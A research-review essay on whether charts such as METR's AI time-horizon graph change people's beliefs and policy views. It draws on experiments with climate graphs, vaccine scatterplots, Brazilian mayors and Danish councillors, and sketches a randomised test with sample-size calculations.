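Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. This fits the results for managers, because people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just learned a lot from the talk might have been more inclined to say they had known little before.

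The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Only about half of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys. The speaker also helped run the study, and the audience may have wanted to please him. The six-point rise is therefore a poor guide to how the same talk would affect a random group of Americans. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety research. This doesn't show that learning the concepts made anyone more concerned, since worried experts may read more about the subject.

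### From worry to policy

Battiston and colleagues did find effects on policy preferences. In the control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

These results conflict less with Menon and Zhang's than they seem to. Menon and Zhang's study was smaller and could have missed effects of 3 to 7 points. The two studies also used different material. Battiston and colleagues wrote their statements as speeches by an imaginary politician, who described what AI would do to the economy and then promised policies to deal with it. People may have responded to the promise as much as to the forecast. A chart contains no promise, so its effect on policy preferences is probably smaller, unless a politician presents it.

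All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. It is odd that a statement would reduce support for government action in general but raise it for several specific kinds. Perhaps just being reminded of AI makes people more likely to support the policies on a list.

Changing a policy preference also didn't make people more willing to act. Everyone could choose one of three petitions on Change.org, and 45% of the control group said they were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by about 3 percentage points. Across the whole study, almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did.

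Seeing AI do one's own work may change policy preferences more than reading about AI in general. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not support for traditional redistribution. Like METR's graph, the videos showed what AI can do, but workers didn't have to work out how a programmer's task related to their own jobs.

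Workers may also be learning what AI can do by using it themselves. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put a 20% chance on losing their job to AI within two years. Among those who used AI at work, ten extra hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even within the same broad occupation. Hartley and colleagues think that using AI teaches people what it can replace, but workers who already fear for their jobs might also use AI more to keep up.

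Even people who agree about the pace of AI can want different policies. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* groups people by how they think AI affects the economy. The largest group, 37.5%, expected AI to replace workers' skills and mainly benefit firms, and favoured taxing and regulating AI. Another 33.5% expected it to complement workers' skills and preferred to help workers adapt. The rest were sceptical or very unsure. If METR's graph convinced the first two groups that AI was improving twice as fast as they had thought, the first might want a tax on automation and the second might want more training courses. A survey that averaged their answers could miss both changes.

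### Experiments without results yet

At least one experiment in progress might include a trend chart. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026) is a registered randomised trial on how beliefs about technological progress affect people's decisions about what to learn. It was due to run from July 2025 to September 2026. The researchers have hidden the design so that participants can't find out what the study is about, and the public registration contains no results.

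In a trial at Cornell, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos in June 2026. The videos would explain how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or, for the control group, an unrelated idea in economics. Participants would then answer questions about jobs, incomes, redistribution and AI regulation. The trial doesn't seem to involve a chart, and the registration doesn't include results.

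Bottan and Preuss begin the questions with "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" for a random half of participants. If this wording changes people's answers, some of the effects that researchers in earlier experiments attributed to forecasts, headlines and speeches may have come from reminding people about AI.

*The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, presented at a conference in April 2026, describes an experiment that corrects people's beliefs about how likely their own job is to be automated, then measures their economic anxiety and support for policies. The conference summary reports no findings.

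### The missing test

A direct test of an AI trend chart would need at least three groups. The first would see METR's current graph. The second would read the same models, dates, time horizons and error ranges in plain text. The third, a control group, would see a graph about AI with no information about progress, such as the number of AI companies based in each country.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of drawing the data as a chart, and comparing the text group with the control group would show the effect of the facts. All three groups would be thinking about AI, so a reminder of AI couldn't explain either difference. The control graph would need to be chosen carefully. Merritt and colleagues replaced their first control, a video about the history of AI, because it risked changing managers' beliefs about productivity.

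Everyone would answer the belief and policy questions before seeing any material, immediately afterwards, and about a month later in what looked like a separate survey. They would answer the questions about understanding only after seeing the material, because asking earlier would teach them what to look for.

| What to measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Belief about the charted quantity | How long a software task will the best AI complete half the time at the end of 2027? |
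| Understanding | If a model has a 12-hour time horizon, how often does it complete a task that takes a person 12 hours? |
| Wider belief | In what year will AI be able to do most office jobs? |
| Policy preference | Should the government require safety tests before companies release new models? |
| Action | A link to a real petition, as in the study by Battiston and colleagues |

The questions about understanding are needed to interpret the rest. If the chart group became much more worried than the text group, but most of its members had misread the success rate, the chart would have changed their beliefs by misleading them.

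Researchers would also need to measure changes in time horizons in doublings rather than hours. At METR's latest estimates, a horizon of about one working week in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trend implies roughly 500 hours by the end of 2027. Take a person who expects 2 hours, sees a chart that implies 512, and changes her answer to 8. If the control group doesn't change its answers, her learning rate in doublings is

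$$\frac{\log_2 8 - \log_2 2}{\log_2 512 - \log_2 2} = \frac{2}{8} = 0.25$$

In hours, it would be 6/510, or about 0.01, which makes it look as if she ignored the chart, though she quadrupled her forecast. Averages in hours would also depend almost entirely on the few people who gave enormous answers. AI Impacts' experience suggests asking for the number in a text box each time. People's answers moved much more in both directions when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

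The study would have to be fairly large, because the difference between a chart and the same facts in text may be small. A reasonable target would be an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, or 5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question where about half of people say yes. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each group would need

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

people. Asking the questions beforehand makes the study more efficient, because researchers can allow for where each person started. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls by about half, to 800 per group. Allowing for 30% of people to ignore the later survey brings it back up to about 1,140, or 3,400 in total.

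That is less than a third of the number Battiston and colleagues recruited. Merritt and colleagues paid each manager $4.40 for a survey of about 20 minutes. At that rate, paying participants for the first round would cost roughly $15,000. An organisation that publishes AI trend charts could probably afford this, but it would be better for it to pay independent researchers to run the study, because it has an obvious interest in the answer.

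With a larger budget, the researchers could add a fourth group that sees the graph alongside its main caveats. If the caveats cancelled most of the graph's effect, as the counterarguments seemed to in AI Impacts' first round, people who saw METR's graph in a full official report would form quite different beliefs from people who saw only a screenshot.

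## Do charts persuade people in other fields?

Researchers have tested how people's beliefs change after seeing charts about drugs, wars, jobs, vaccines and the climate, but they have not done this for AI charts. People who saw a clear chart usually ended up with a more accurate idea of the quantity it showed. Their opinions on the wider issue changed less, and often not at all.

Psychologists call these two outcomes beliefs and attitudes. In *When do data visualizations persuade?*, Markant, Rogha and colleagues (2023) define a belief as agreement that a claim is true, and an attitude as an overall judgment for or against something. For example, thinking that death rates are lower where more people are vaccinated is a belief, and favouring vaccination is an attitude. Attitudes also depend on identity, emotion and personal values, so someone can drop a false belief and keep the attitude it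 seemed to support. In one experiment they describe, people learned that vaccines don't cause autism but became no more willing to vaccinate.

### Does a chart beat words or a table?

In *Blinded with science*, Tal and Wansink (2014) reported that people who read about a new drug were more likely to believe it worked if the text came with a trivial graph. They argued that charts offer a "veneer of science". Legally Sociable's *Adding a chart to scientific findings makes it more persuasive* (2014) reproduces a press account of the evidence for this explanation. People who had seen the chart were not much more likely to recall the results half an hour later, and the effect was strongest among people who agreed with the statement "I believe in science". If Tal and Wansink were right, METR's graph could persuade people who don't understand it, just by looking technical.

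In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, Dragicevic and Jansen (2017) repeated the test in four online experiments with 623 people in total and did not find the effect. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to help people judge how well the drug worked, but only very slightly. Dragicevic and Jansen acknowledge that the original effect might appear under special conditions. But people should be easy to persuade about an unknown drug, since they have no reason to resist the message, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that any graph will impress people.

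Graphs did much better in three experiments on facts that some Americans had a political reason to get wrong, reported in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2017). In the first, in October 2008, some people in a national sample of 1,000 saw a graph of insurgent attacks in Iraq, which had fallen sharply after President Bush sent more troops. In February 2011, about 470 people took part in a similar experiment on job growth under President Obama. That summer, about 357 Republicans answered questions on global warming after seeing a graph of temperatures since 1940, a paragraph about the same data, or neither.

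| Group | Mistaken answer | No information | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of leaving Iraq | Attacks rose or stayed the same | 56% | 33% |
| Strong Republicans | Temperatures fell or stayed the same | 35% | 12% |
| Other Republicans | Temperatures fell or stayed the same | 49% | 10% |
| Strong Republicans | Global warming is an unproven theory | 50% | 48% |
| Other Republicans | Global warming is an unproven theory | 65% | 41% |

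The graphs in Nyhan and Reifler's study had large effects on people's answers to questions they addressed directly. The temperature graph also made less committed Republicans more likely to accept global warming as a fact, but had almost no effect on strong Republicans. The difference between the two groups is uncertain. Each group had roughly 30 people in each of the six experimental conditions, and Nyhan and Reifler couldn't rule out that the two groups responded alike.

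The jobs experiment produced the largest change, though part of it may come from the wording of the question. Among people who disapproved of Obama's economic record and considered the economy the most important issue, 93% of those who saw no graph said the number of jobs had fallen or stayed about the same. The graph reduced that share by roughly 70 percentage points. But the number of jobs had risen only from 129.3 million to 130.3 million, or 0.8%. People could reasonably call that "about the same", but Nyhan and Reifler counted the answer as a mistake. Some people may have learned from the graph that jobs had grown, and others only that 0.8% was supposed to count as a rise.

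The temperature experiment is the most useful for thinking about AI charts because it compared a graph with a paragraph. The paragraph didn't significantly change beliefs about temperature, and the graph was clearly more effective. The difference doesn't seem to come from attention or memory, since people spent about as long on each and remembered similar amounts. Nyhan and Reifler's explanation is that readers can see the trend in a line graph but have to work it out from the numbers in a paragraph. The graph also plotted four sets of measurements, so readers could see that they agreed.

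The chart may have helped with temperatures and not with the drug because a drug trial's result is a comparison of two numbers, which fits easily into a sentence, while seventy years of temperatures do not. METR's graph shows dozens of models over several years, which makes it more like the temperature graph, so people will probably learn more from it than from a sentence giving the latest time horizon and doubling time.

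However, Nyhan and Reifler found no measurable difference between the graph and the paragraph in their effect on the wider question of whether people thought global warming was an unproven theory. Each condition had so few people that the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but the result fits the general pattern that charts have less effect on questions less closely related to the data they plot.

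In 2014, Anshul Vikram Pandey and colleagues tested whether charts persuade people more than tables do. They expected charts to be more persuasive, according to Fratamico's (2014) slides on their paper, *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*. According to Markant and colleagues' summary, statistical evidence changed attitudes more among people who had no strong view to begin with, and within that group bar and line charts changed attitudes more than tables of the same data. A later experiment by Heyer and colleagues, described in the same summary, found that charts built into a story changed attitudes more than text did, but that asking people to guess the data beforehand made no significant difference to their attitudes.

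No recent meta-analysis seems to combine the experiments comparing charts with text. The closest meta-analyses compare statistics with stories. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories made people see more risk and feel more inclined to act, while statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, such as when the figures were local. An earlier meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories had more influence on intentions.

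The two differ somewhat on attitudes, but both find stories better at getting people to act. That is consistent with the congressional hearings of 2026, where one break-in by AI agents dominated the discussion and growth rates hardly came up. Campaigners should probably use a graph to show a senator how fast AI is improving, but describe an incident if they want the senator to introduce a bill.

### When people already hold a view

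Markant and colleagues measured beliefs and attitudes separately in the same people. They showed 331 Americans six scatterplots about COVID-19 vaccination and six about trade unions, all using real data on American states. In a scatterplot of vaccination and deaths, for example, each dot is a state, and the dots slope downwards if states with more vaccination had fewer deaths. Before and after each plot, people tilted a line on the screen to show what they thought the relationship was. They also rated their support for vaccination or union membership before the first plot on each topic and after the last.

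Beliefs changed a lot, though less among people with strong attitudes. People with a neutral attitude moved their beliefs almost all the way to the slope in the data (a learning rate close to 1). People opposed to vaccination barely changed their beliefs about deaths after seeing a plot that favoured vaccines, but they learned about as much as everyone else from the one plot that could be read as evidence against vaccines.

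A learning rate of 1 is suspiciously high. People drew their second line just after seeing a line on the plot, and some probably copied it, even though Markant and colleagues asked for "genuine beliefs" to discourage this. The study also had no control group that answered twice without seeing data. Comparing people with strong and weak attitudes is more informative than the overall rate, since both groups had the same opportunity to copy.

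The average shift in support was close to zero for both topics, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out anything larger than about 0.07 points on a scale where the strongest opinion scored 4. This is weaker evidence than it seems that charts don't change attitudes. The union plots pointed in different directions, so there was little reason to expect an overall shift, and most people already strongly supported vaccination. A fairer test would show undecided people a set of charts that all point the same way. Learning about AI from METR's graph is closer to that situation.

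The researchers also varied how the plots displayed uncertainty. Some people saw only the best-fitting line, while others also saw a spread of alternative lines consistent with the data. The spread seemed to matter only for people with strong attitudes, whose beliefs changed even less when they saw it. They may have looked among the alternatives for a line that suited their views. Markant and colleagues are cautious about this result because statistical models without this effect fitted the data about as well.

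If this holds, METR's error bars could affect readers differently. Someone with no opinion about AI would mostly follow the trend line. A committed sceptic would see that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours and settle on 5, while someone who already expects an AI takeover would settle on 66. That is still not a good reason to leave out the range. Markant and colleagues also cite five experiments by van der Bles and colleagues in which giving uncertainty as numbers reduced trust only slightly.

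Nyhan and Reifler tested whether this resistance arises because people feel threatened by facts that would mean their side was wrong. They asked some people to write about a time when a value they cared about had made them feel good about themselves, which is supposed to make unwelcome facts easier to face. Among supporters of leaving Iraq who saw no graph, this exercise reduced the share with the mistaken belief from 56% to 40%.

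These people had received no new information about Iraq, so some of them probably already suspected that attacks had fallen and didn't like to admit it. But the exercise didn't make the graph more effective. Of the people who did the exercise and saw the graph, 38% still gave a mistaken answer, compared with 33% of those who only saw the graph. The other two experiments also had mixed results, and the theory behind the exercise predicted a stronger effect.

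With AI, the threatening fact may concern a reader's job more than their party. A programmer who sees a graph showing that AI can complete a week's programming might dispute it because accepting it is painful, or because she knows how contrived the test tasks are. Her survey answers would look the same either way. Researchers could separate the two reasons by asking her how fast AI is improving at a job that isn't hers.

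### Forecasting from a trend

In the experiments on Iraq, jobs and temperatures, the answer was on the graph. METR's graph is often used to make people think about the future, so they have to continue the line themselves. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) tested how people do this with climate data in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*. They showed 2,400 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and asked how much ice there would be in 2025. NASA's projections implied 4.04 million square kilometres, which was lower than the last point on the graph. Participants could earn up to $2.50 for accuracy.

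Many got even the direction wrong. Including some extra trials, about 39% of conservatives and 26% of liberals gave a forecast at or above the last point. By comparison, only 10% to 12% of the Republicans who saw Nyhan and Reifler's temperature graph misjudged its trend. The samples and topics differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that the forecasters had to decide what would happen next rather than just read a graph.

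People can make poor forecasts when they give too much weight to the last few data points. Psychologists call this end-point bias, which *How to overcome end-point bias in the media to make smarter decisions* describes as mistaking a recent fluctuation for the reversal of a long-term trend. After Arctic sea ice reached a historic low in 2012 and recovered somewhat in 2013, a Fox News story reported that it was "up 60 percent". A large rise from an unusually bad year is compatible with a long-term decline, but liberals and moderates who read the story were less likely to predict that decline, as conservatives had been in an earlier study (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2016). People can therefore misread a trend without a political motive. However, Bruce Hardy and Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who ran the study, found that a fuller explanation built around the long-term data could overcome the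 bias.

Political motives may affect which part of a chart people look at. *Motivated Attention in Climate Change Perception and Action* describes an experiment in which people viewed a temperature curve that was flat and then rose. Liberals paid more attention than conservatives to the rising part and gave higher estimates of the total warming. Liberals who looked more at the rise also estimated more warming. This link was weaker among conservatives and didn't appear when the curve was about a neutral subject. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and the link might also arise because people who already believe in more warming look more at the part that confirms it.

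Guilbeault and colleagues mainly tested whether seeing other people's answers would improve forecasts. Everyone could revise their forecast twice. The control groups just had more time to think, which raised the share who got the direction right by only 3 percentage points among conservatives and 5 among liberals. Other participants joined anonymous networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, in which each person saw the average forecast of four others. By the end, 88% of conservatives and 86% of liberals in these networks had the direction right, according to Penn Today.

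This probably works because a person who expects more ice has a reason to look at the graph again after seeing that four others, on average, expect less. It works best when the others don't share the same mistake. In additional trials with conservative-only networks, 71% ended with the right direction, 17 percentage points fewer than in the mixed networks.

In the best-known result, the researchers put the Democratic donkey and Republican elephant at the bottom of the screen, and the improvements "vanished completely", as Damon Centola told Penn Today. PBS's *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts* attributes this to priming, in which a small cue brings party loyalties to mind before people interpret the evidence.

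The researchers also measured how far each forecast was from NASA's figure, and these results, reported in the paper's supplement, make the effect look less dramatic. For conservatives, the average error fell by 0.57 million square kilometres in the anonymous networks, 0.56 million in the networks with party logos, 0.57 million in the networks that revealed each person's political views, and 0.33 million in the control groups. Only the anonymous networks' improvement was statistically distinguishable from that of the control groups, but the three network figures are nearly identical, so the logos did almost nothing on this measure. The logos may have stopped people from crossing the line between "more ice" and "less ice", but not from moving towards it.

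Centola also said that "new scientific information does not change people's minds", but his experiment couldn't test this because everyone in it saw NASA's graph. The conservatives might have done even worse without it. Nyhan and Reifler's experiments did compare people who saw a graph with people who didn't, and a graph alone changed many people's minds about facts.

Guilbeault and colleagues couldn't identify any long-term effect on climate beliefs. People can learn to forecast sea ice correctly for a small payment without changing their opinions about global warming.

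### Did the lake freeze?

The kind of data on a chart can matter as much as the trend. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that people adapt to slightly warmer winters but notice when they can't skate. The idea came from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, where Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, had learned that residents used to skate on the lake and now rarely could.

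The researchers told people about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of ice-skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen in each of those winters. The two sets of data had equally strong trends. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated climate change's effect on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With real data from five lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

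Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake data gave higher ratings than those who saw temperatures, by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). About two thirds of the people who saw the lake data gave a higher rating than the average person who saw temperatures. This is a substantial effect for a change in how a graph presents the same trend. But everyone saw a graph, so the experiments can't measure how much either graph changed people's minds.

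People may care more about skating than about a few degrees, but Liu and colleagues think an "illusion" of sudden change also plays a part. In a follow-up with about 400 people, 73% of those who saw the lake data thought they saw a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The change was gradual in both sets of data.

An invented example helps explain why the illusion is so easy to fall for. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter average is below −1°C, and winters vary around their long-term average with a standard deviation of 1°C. As the long-term average rises from −3°C to +1°C, one degree at a time, the chance that the lake freezes goes from 98% to 84%, 50%, 16% and 2%. The warming is steady, but more than two thirds of the fall happens in the middle two degrees. A graph of the lake would show ice in almost every winter at one end, in almost none at the other,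 and a fairly short mixed period between them, so a reader who remembers only the two ends will remember a sudden change.

Liu's group doesn't consider this misleading, since both graphs are accurate. "We are not hoodwinking people," Rachit Dubey, a co-author, told Gizmodo. Nobody chose the data selectively, but a graph that leads more people to see a sudden shift that isn't there makes them more worried and less accurate about whether a shift happened. The group's account, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, describes noticing climate change as a first step and leaves the question of whether people then act to future research.

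The warming stripes are a reason not to assume that a striking graph persuades people. The climate scientist Ed Hawkins designed them in 2018 as a row of coloured bars, one per year, that turn from blue to red as the planet warms. They have appeared on buildings, clothes and festival stages, usually with no numbers. The bars come in many shades, so they are a continuous graph without an axis, although SciComm Bites gives them as an example of yes-or-no climate data.

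Dawson, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Stripes?*, tested climate stripes on 315 people in Britain. One group saw the usual stripes, another saw purple and yellow ones, and a control group saw none. The stripes had no significant effect on how risky people thought climate change was, how they felt about it, or how they would divide government money. The control group gave 28% of an imaginary budget to the environment, and the group that saw the usual stripes gave 27%.

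Seeing the warming stripes didn't teach people the size of the warming either. The world has warmed by about 1.1°C since the late 19th century, but the average guess across all groups was 6.8°C. Among people who had never seen the stripes before the study, those shown them guessed 7.5°C and the control group guessed 5.9°C. Dawson and colleagues note that overestimating past warming could make people less worried about the future. Another 2.5°C sounds mild to someone who thinks the world has already warmed by 7°C.

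The researchers also found that people who saw stripes were less willing to cut their own emissions or vote for climate policies. Their average willingness was 5.7 out of 10, compared with 6.2 in the control group. This result is fragile, because it was statistically significant only when the researchers tested for a change in one direction or adjusted for other differences between people. Most of the drop also came from the purple and yellow stripes, which people disliked. Averaging the individual answers gives about 5.9 for the usual stripes and 5.4 for the purple and yellow ones. The stripes didn't make people more willing to act in this experiment, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that the stripes on public buildings put people off climate action.

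A second study, also of 315 people, added the labels that Hawkins had left off to make his graph accessible to everyone. People who saw stripes with both dates and temperatures estimated past and future warming more accurately, and they liked the graph more.

### What carries over to AI charts

METR's graph plots a less familiar quantity than temperature or jobs. Nyhan and Reifler's readers already knew what a job was. A time horizon looks familiar because it is measured in hours, but readers could learn the slope of the line and still be wrong about what is growing. The results for labelled stripes suggest an easy remedy, which is to put "time the task takes a human expert, at 50% success" on the axis itself, so that the explanation stays with the graph in screenshots.

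Text added to a chart can also mislead. A study led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Berkeley found that people drew different conclusions from the same chart when its annotations differed. If one newspaper labeled METR's line "AI matches a human week" and another labeled it "AI fails half the time", both could be accurate and still leave readers with very different beliefs.

End-point bias is probably a bigger problem for AI than for sea ice. Each new model becomes the last point on the graph and gets the most attention, and for the most capable models that point is also the least certain. One surprisingly weak or strong release could convince readers that progress has stalled or taken off. Readers of METR's graph are more likely to misjudge the pace of progress than its direction, because people tend to underestimate exponential growth and often misread the logarithmic scales researchers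 use to display it. The line has gone up for years, so they are unlikely to get the direction wrong, as so many did with sea ice.

An AI chart could resemble the frozen lake chart if, instead of plotting time horizons, it showed whether each new model managed one particular job that takes a person eight hours. Under METR's fitted success curve, with the same realistic steepness as in the earlier example, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed about 14% of the time and a model with a 64-hour horizon about 86% of the time. The horizon doubles six times between those two models, which takes about 22 months at METR's latest pace. In that time the chart would change from mostly failures to mostly successes, and many readers would think the ability had arrived suddenly, even though METR's graph shows steady growth.

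This may be part of why Claude Mythos Preview seemed so abrupt to bankers. They noticed only that a model could now find flaws in their systems, while Meserole saw a point near a trend line. A yes-or-no chart would probably alarm the public more than METR's does, but it would be useless for forecasting, because repeated success at an eight-hour job doesn't show when AI will manage a month-long one.

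Charts about AI may have an advantage because opinions on AI are less fixed by party than opinions on climate change or vaccines. At the House roundtable in April 2026, members of both parties were alarmed. If most people have no firm attitude yet, the work of Pandey and of Markant suggests that charts could change their beliefs a good deal, and perhaps their attitudes too. Charts could lose this advantage if one party adopts the cause. When a senator holds up a graph on television, it is already associated with the senator's party.

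Researchers could check this by adding party logos for a random half of the people in a test of METR's graph. To find out whether the logos cancel the chart's effect, they would have to compare two differences, each with its own error, which takes about four times as many people as measuring the effect itself. The test of a chart against plain text needed 3,400 people, so this one would need roughly 13,600.

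## Do policymakers change their minds when shown evidence?

Outside AI, policymakers who are shown a new research finding usually shift their views partway towards it, and some later change a policy. But they respond too little to how precise the finding is, and they often misread numbers that conflict with their politics. No published experiment appears to have tested an AI trend chart on policymakers. The evidence on AI comes mainly from two surveys of local American officials and a British campaign's record of its own meetings.

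### How far Brazilian officials moved

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments in Brazil, where mayors have a lot of power over local schools, health and taxes. In one, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Nearly all then learned the result of one of four real trials, chosen at random, and gave a new estimate.

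On average, the officials gave about two thirds of the weight to their own earlier estimate and one third to the trial, a learning rate of roughly 0.33. Those who saw a small trial from Michigan, which had found a large effect, then expected a gain of 0.49 standard deviations. Those who saw a much bigger American trial, which had found a small effect, expected 0.35. Because officials were offered one of the trials at random, most of that difference must come from the trials.

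About 28% of individual officials didn't change their estimates, 43% moved partway toward the trial's result, 13% overshot it, and 15% moved away from it. Some of this variation is probably due to rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1 standard deviations.

The officials were also curious about the trials' results. Each had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they offered 45 of them, worth about $36, to learn one result. They gave the second trial they saw about 30% less weight than the first. METR's graph might similarly influence people less each time they see it, but its new points show recent developments, whereas a second trial of a childhood programme measures much the same thing as the first.

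Officials gave larger trials more weight, but not enough. A trial in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica. If only size mattered, officials should have given it 10.9 times as much weight relative to their own estimate, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. An official who reads METR's graph this way would trust the newest points too much relative to the older, better-measured ones, because the newest points rest on very few long tasks.

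### From a belief to a policy

The other Brazilian experiment tracked what mayors did. It involved the mayors of 1,818 municipalities at a convention in late 2016. The researchers invited a random half of them to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask about their tax policies.

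Attending the session made municipalities 10.3 percentage points more likely to use reminders, from a base of 32%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be very small or twice the estimate. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation raised the use of reminders by about 4 points.

Beliefs had changed as well. The session gave 12% as the main estimate of how much the letters raise tax payments. More than a year later, both mayors and tax officials in municipalities whose mayor had attended gave answers about 20% closer to that figure than the control group did, so the information seems to have spread to staff. The effect lasted far longer than that of the Texas television advertisements, which had mostly faded within about a week.

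However, the letters were an easy case because they were cheap and uncontroversial, and mayors already wanted more revenue. The mayors also trusted the association that hosted the convention. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked just as well.

The session also gave mayors something specific to do and showed them an example letter. But an official who learns from a trend chart that the length of cyber tasks AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months still has to work out whether to secure the local hospital, regulate AI companies or do nothing. AISI's advice to invest in basic security now is closer to the Brazilian case, because a council could act on it without waiting for a national law.

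### Good news and error bars

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) comes closer to testing a chart, because it presented evidence as bar charts. Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only about a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers and staff who run aid programmes.

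Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, then did so again after seeing invented results from two studies. The researchers randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether the bars showing them had narrow error ranges, wide ones or none.

Compared with bad news, good news roughly doubled the odds that someone moved more than halfway towards the new results. Hjort and colleagues found no bias towards good news in Brazil, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one, so the two studies may not conflict.

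If officials also learn more readily from good news about AI, the same graph could affect ministers differently. A minister who has promised that AI will bring economic growth would welcome a strong new model and quickly revise their expectations, while one who dreads mass unemployment might revise theirs more after a model that fell below the trend.

The results on error ranges are less clear. Participants seemed to respond less to the width of the range than they should have, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of three main tests. But when they divided real money between programmes in another part of the survey, wide error ranges led them to give 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to further research.

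Small biases can add up. Vivalt and Coville simulated someone with the typical biases reading six studies of a programme. This person would expect an effect about 9% larger than an unbiased reader would and be overconfident, with a range of plausible effects about 31% too narrow.

The researchers also found that people took more notice of a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of an equivalent confidence interval. METR might therefore convey the imprecision of a 12-hour estimate better by noting in a caption that only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer than by showing an error bar from 5 to 66 hours.

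Policymakers in the survey were more optimistic than researchers about how well programmes would work, and more certain of their predictions, despite knowing less about the programmes. Someone who knows little about AI may therefore still have an opinion that is hard to change.

### When the numbers favour the other side

The mayors had little political reason to resist a finding about childhood programmes or reminder letters. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) chose a subject on which politicians disagree: whether public or private organisations provide better services. In late 2014, 954 Danish city councillors took part, 39% of the country's total.

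Some of the councillors saw a table of invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. One school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the other had 47 and 9. The second school did better, with 84% of parents satisfied compared with 77%, but a hasty reader might pick the first because 107 is the biggest number.

When the schools were called A and B, about three quarters of councillors chose correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. Their politics mattered a lot when the schools were labelled "public" and "private". In this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84% to 98% of councillors answered correctly when the figures suited their views, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views conflicted most with the figures. Councillors probably checked the arithmetic more carefully when their first impression was unwelcome.

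In a third experiment, the researchers gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures that all favoured the same provider. They expected more evidence to reduce the bias, but it didn't. When the private provider did better, political views mattered more with five rows than with one. An official who dislikes what METR's graph implies may therefore be no easier to persuade with four trend charts than with one.

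A rising line is harder to misread than the Danish table, because nobody has to calculate percentages. The bias is more likely to affect what an official thinks the line means. Someone who opposes AI regulation can point out that METR's tasks are tidier than real work and that the models fail half the time. These are good objections, but someone who already wants regulation has less reason to look for them. Christensen and Moynihan, who study how policymakers interpret information, describe a similar response, in which people play down information that doesn't support the conclusion they want.

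The bias was about as strong in a later sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes. Vivalt and Coville likewise found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, researchers and people recruited online. Experiments on the public are therefore a better guide to how policymakers respond to evidence than one might expect, although the two groups often start with different beliefs.

### Making a large change look large

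Officials can understand a number and still respond weakly to its size. In 2021, Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked 192 American federal employees from 22 agencies how much they valued various government programmes (Office of Evaluation Sciences, *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*).

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, report an elasticity of 0.33. This means that when a programme's impact rose by 1%, the value officials put on it rose by only about 0.33%. A doubling of impact raises the value by

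$$2^{0.33} - 1 \approx 26\%$$

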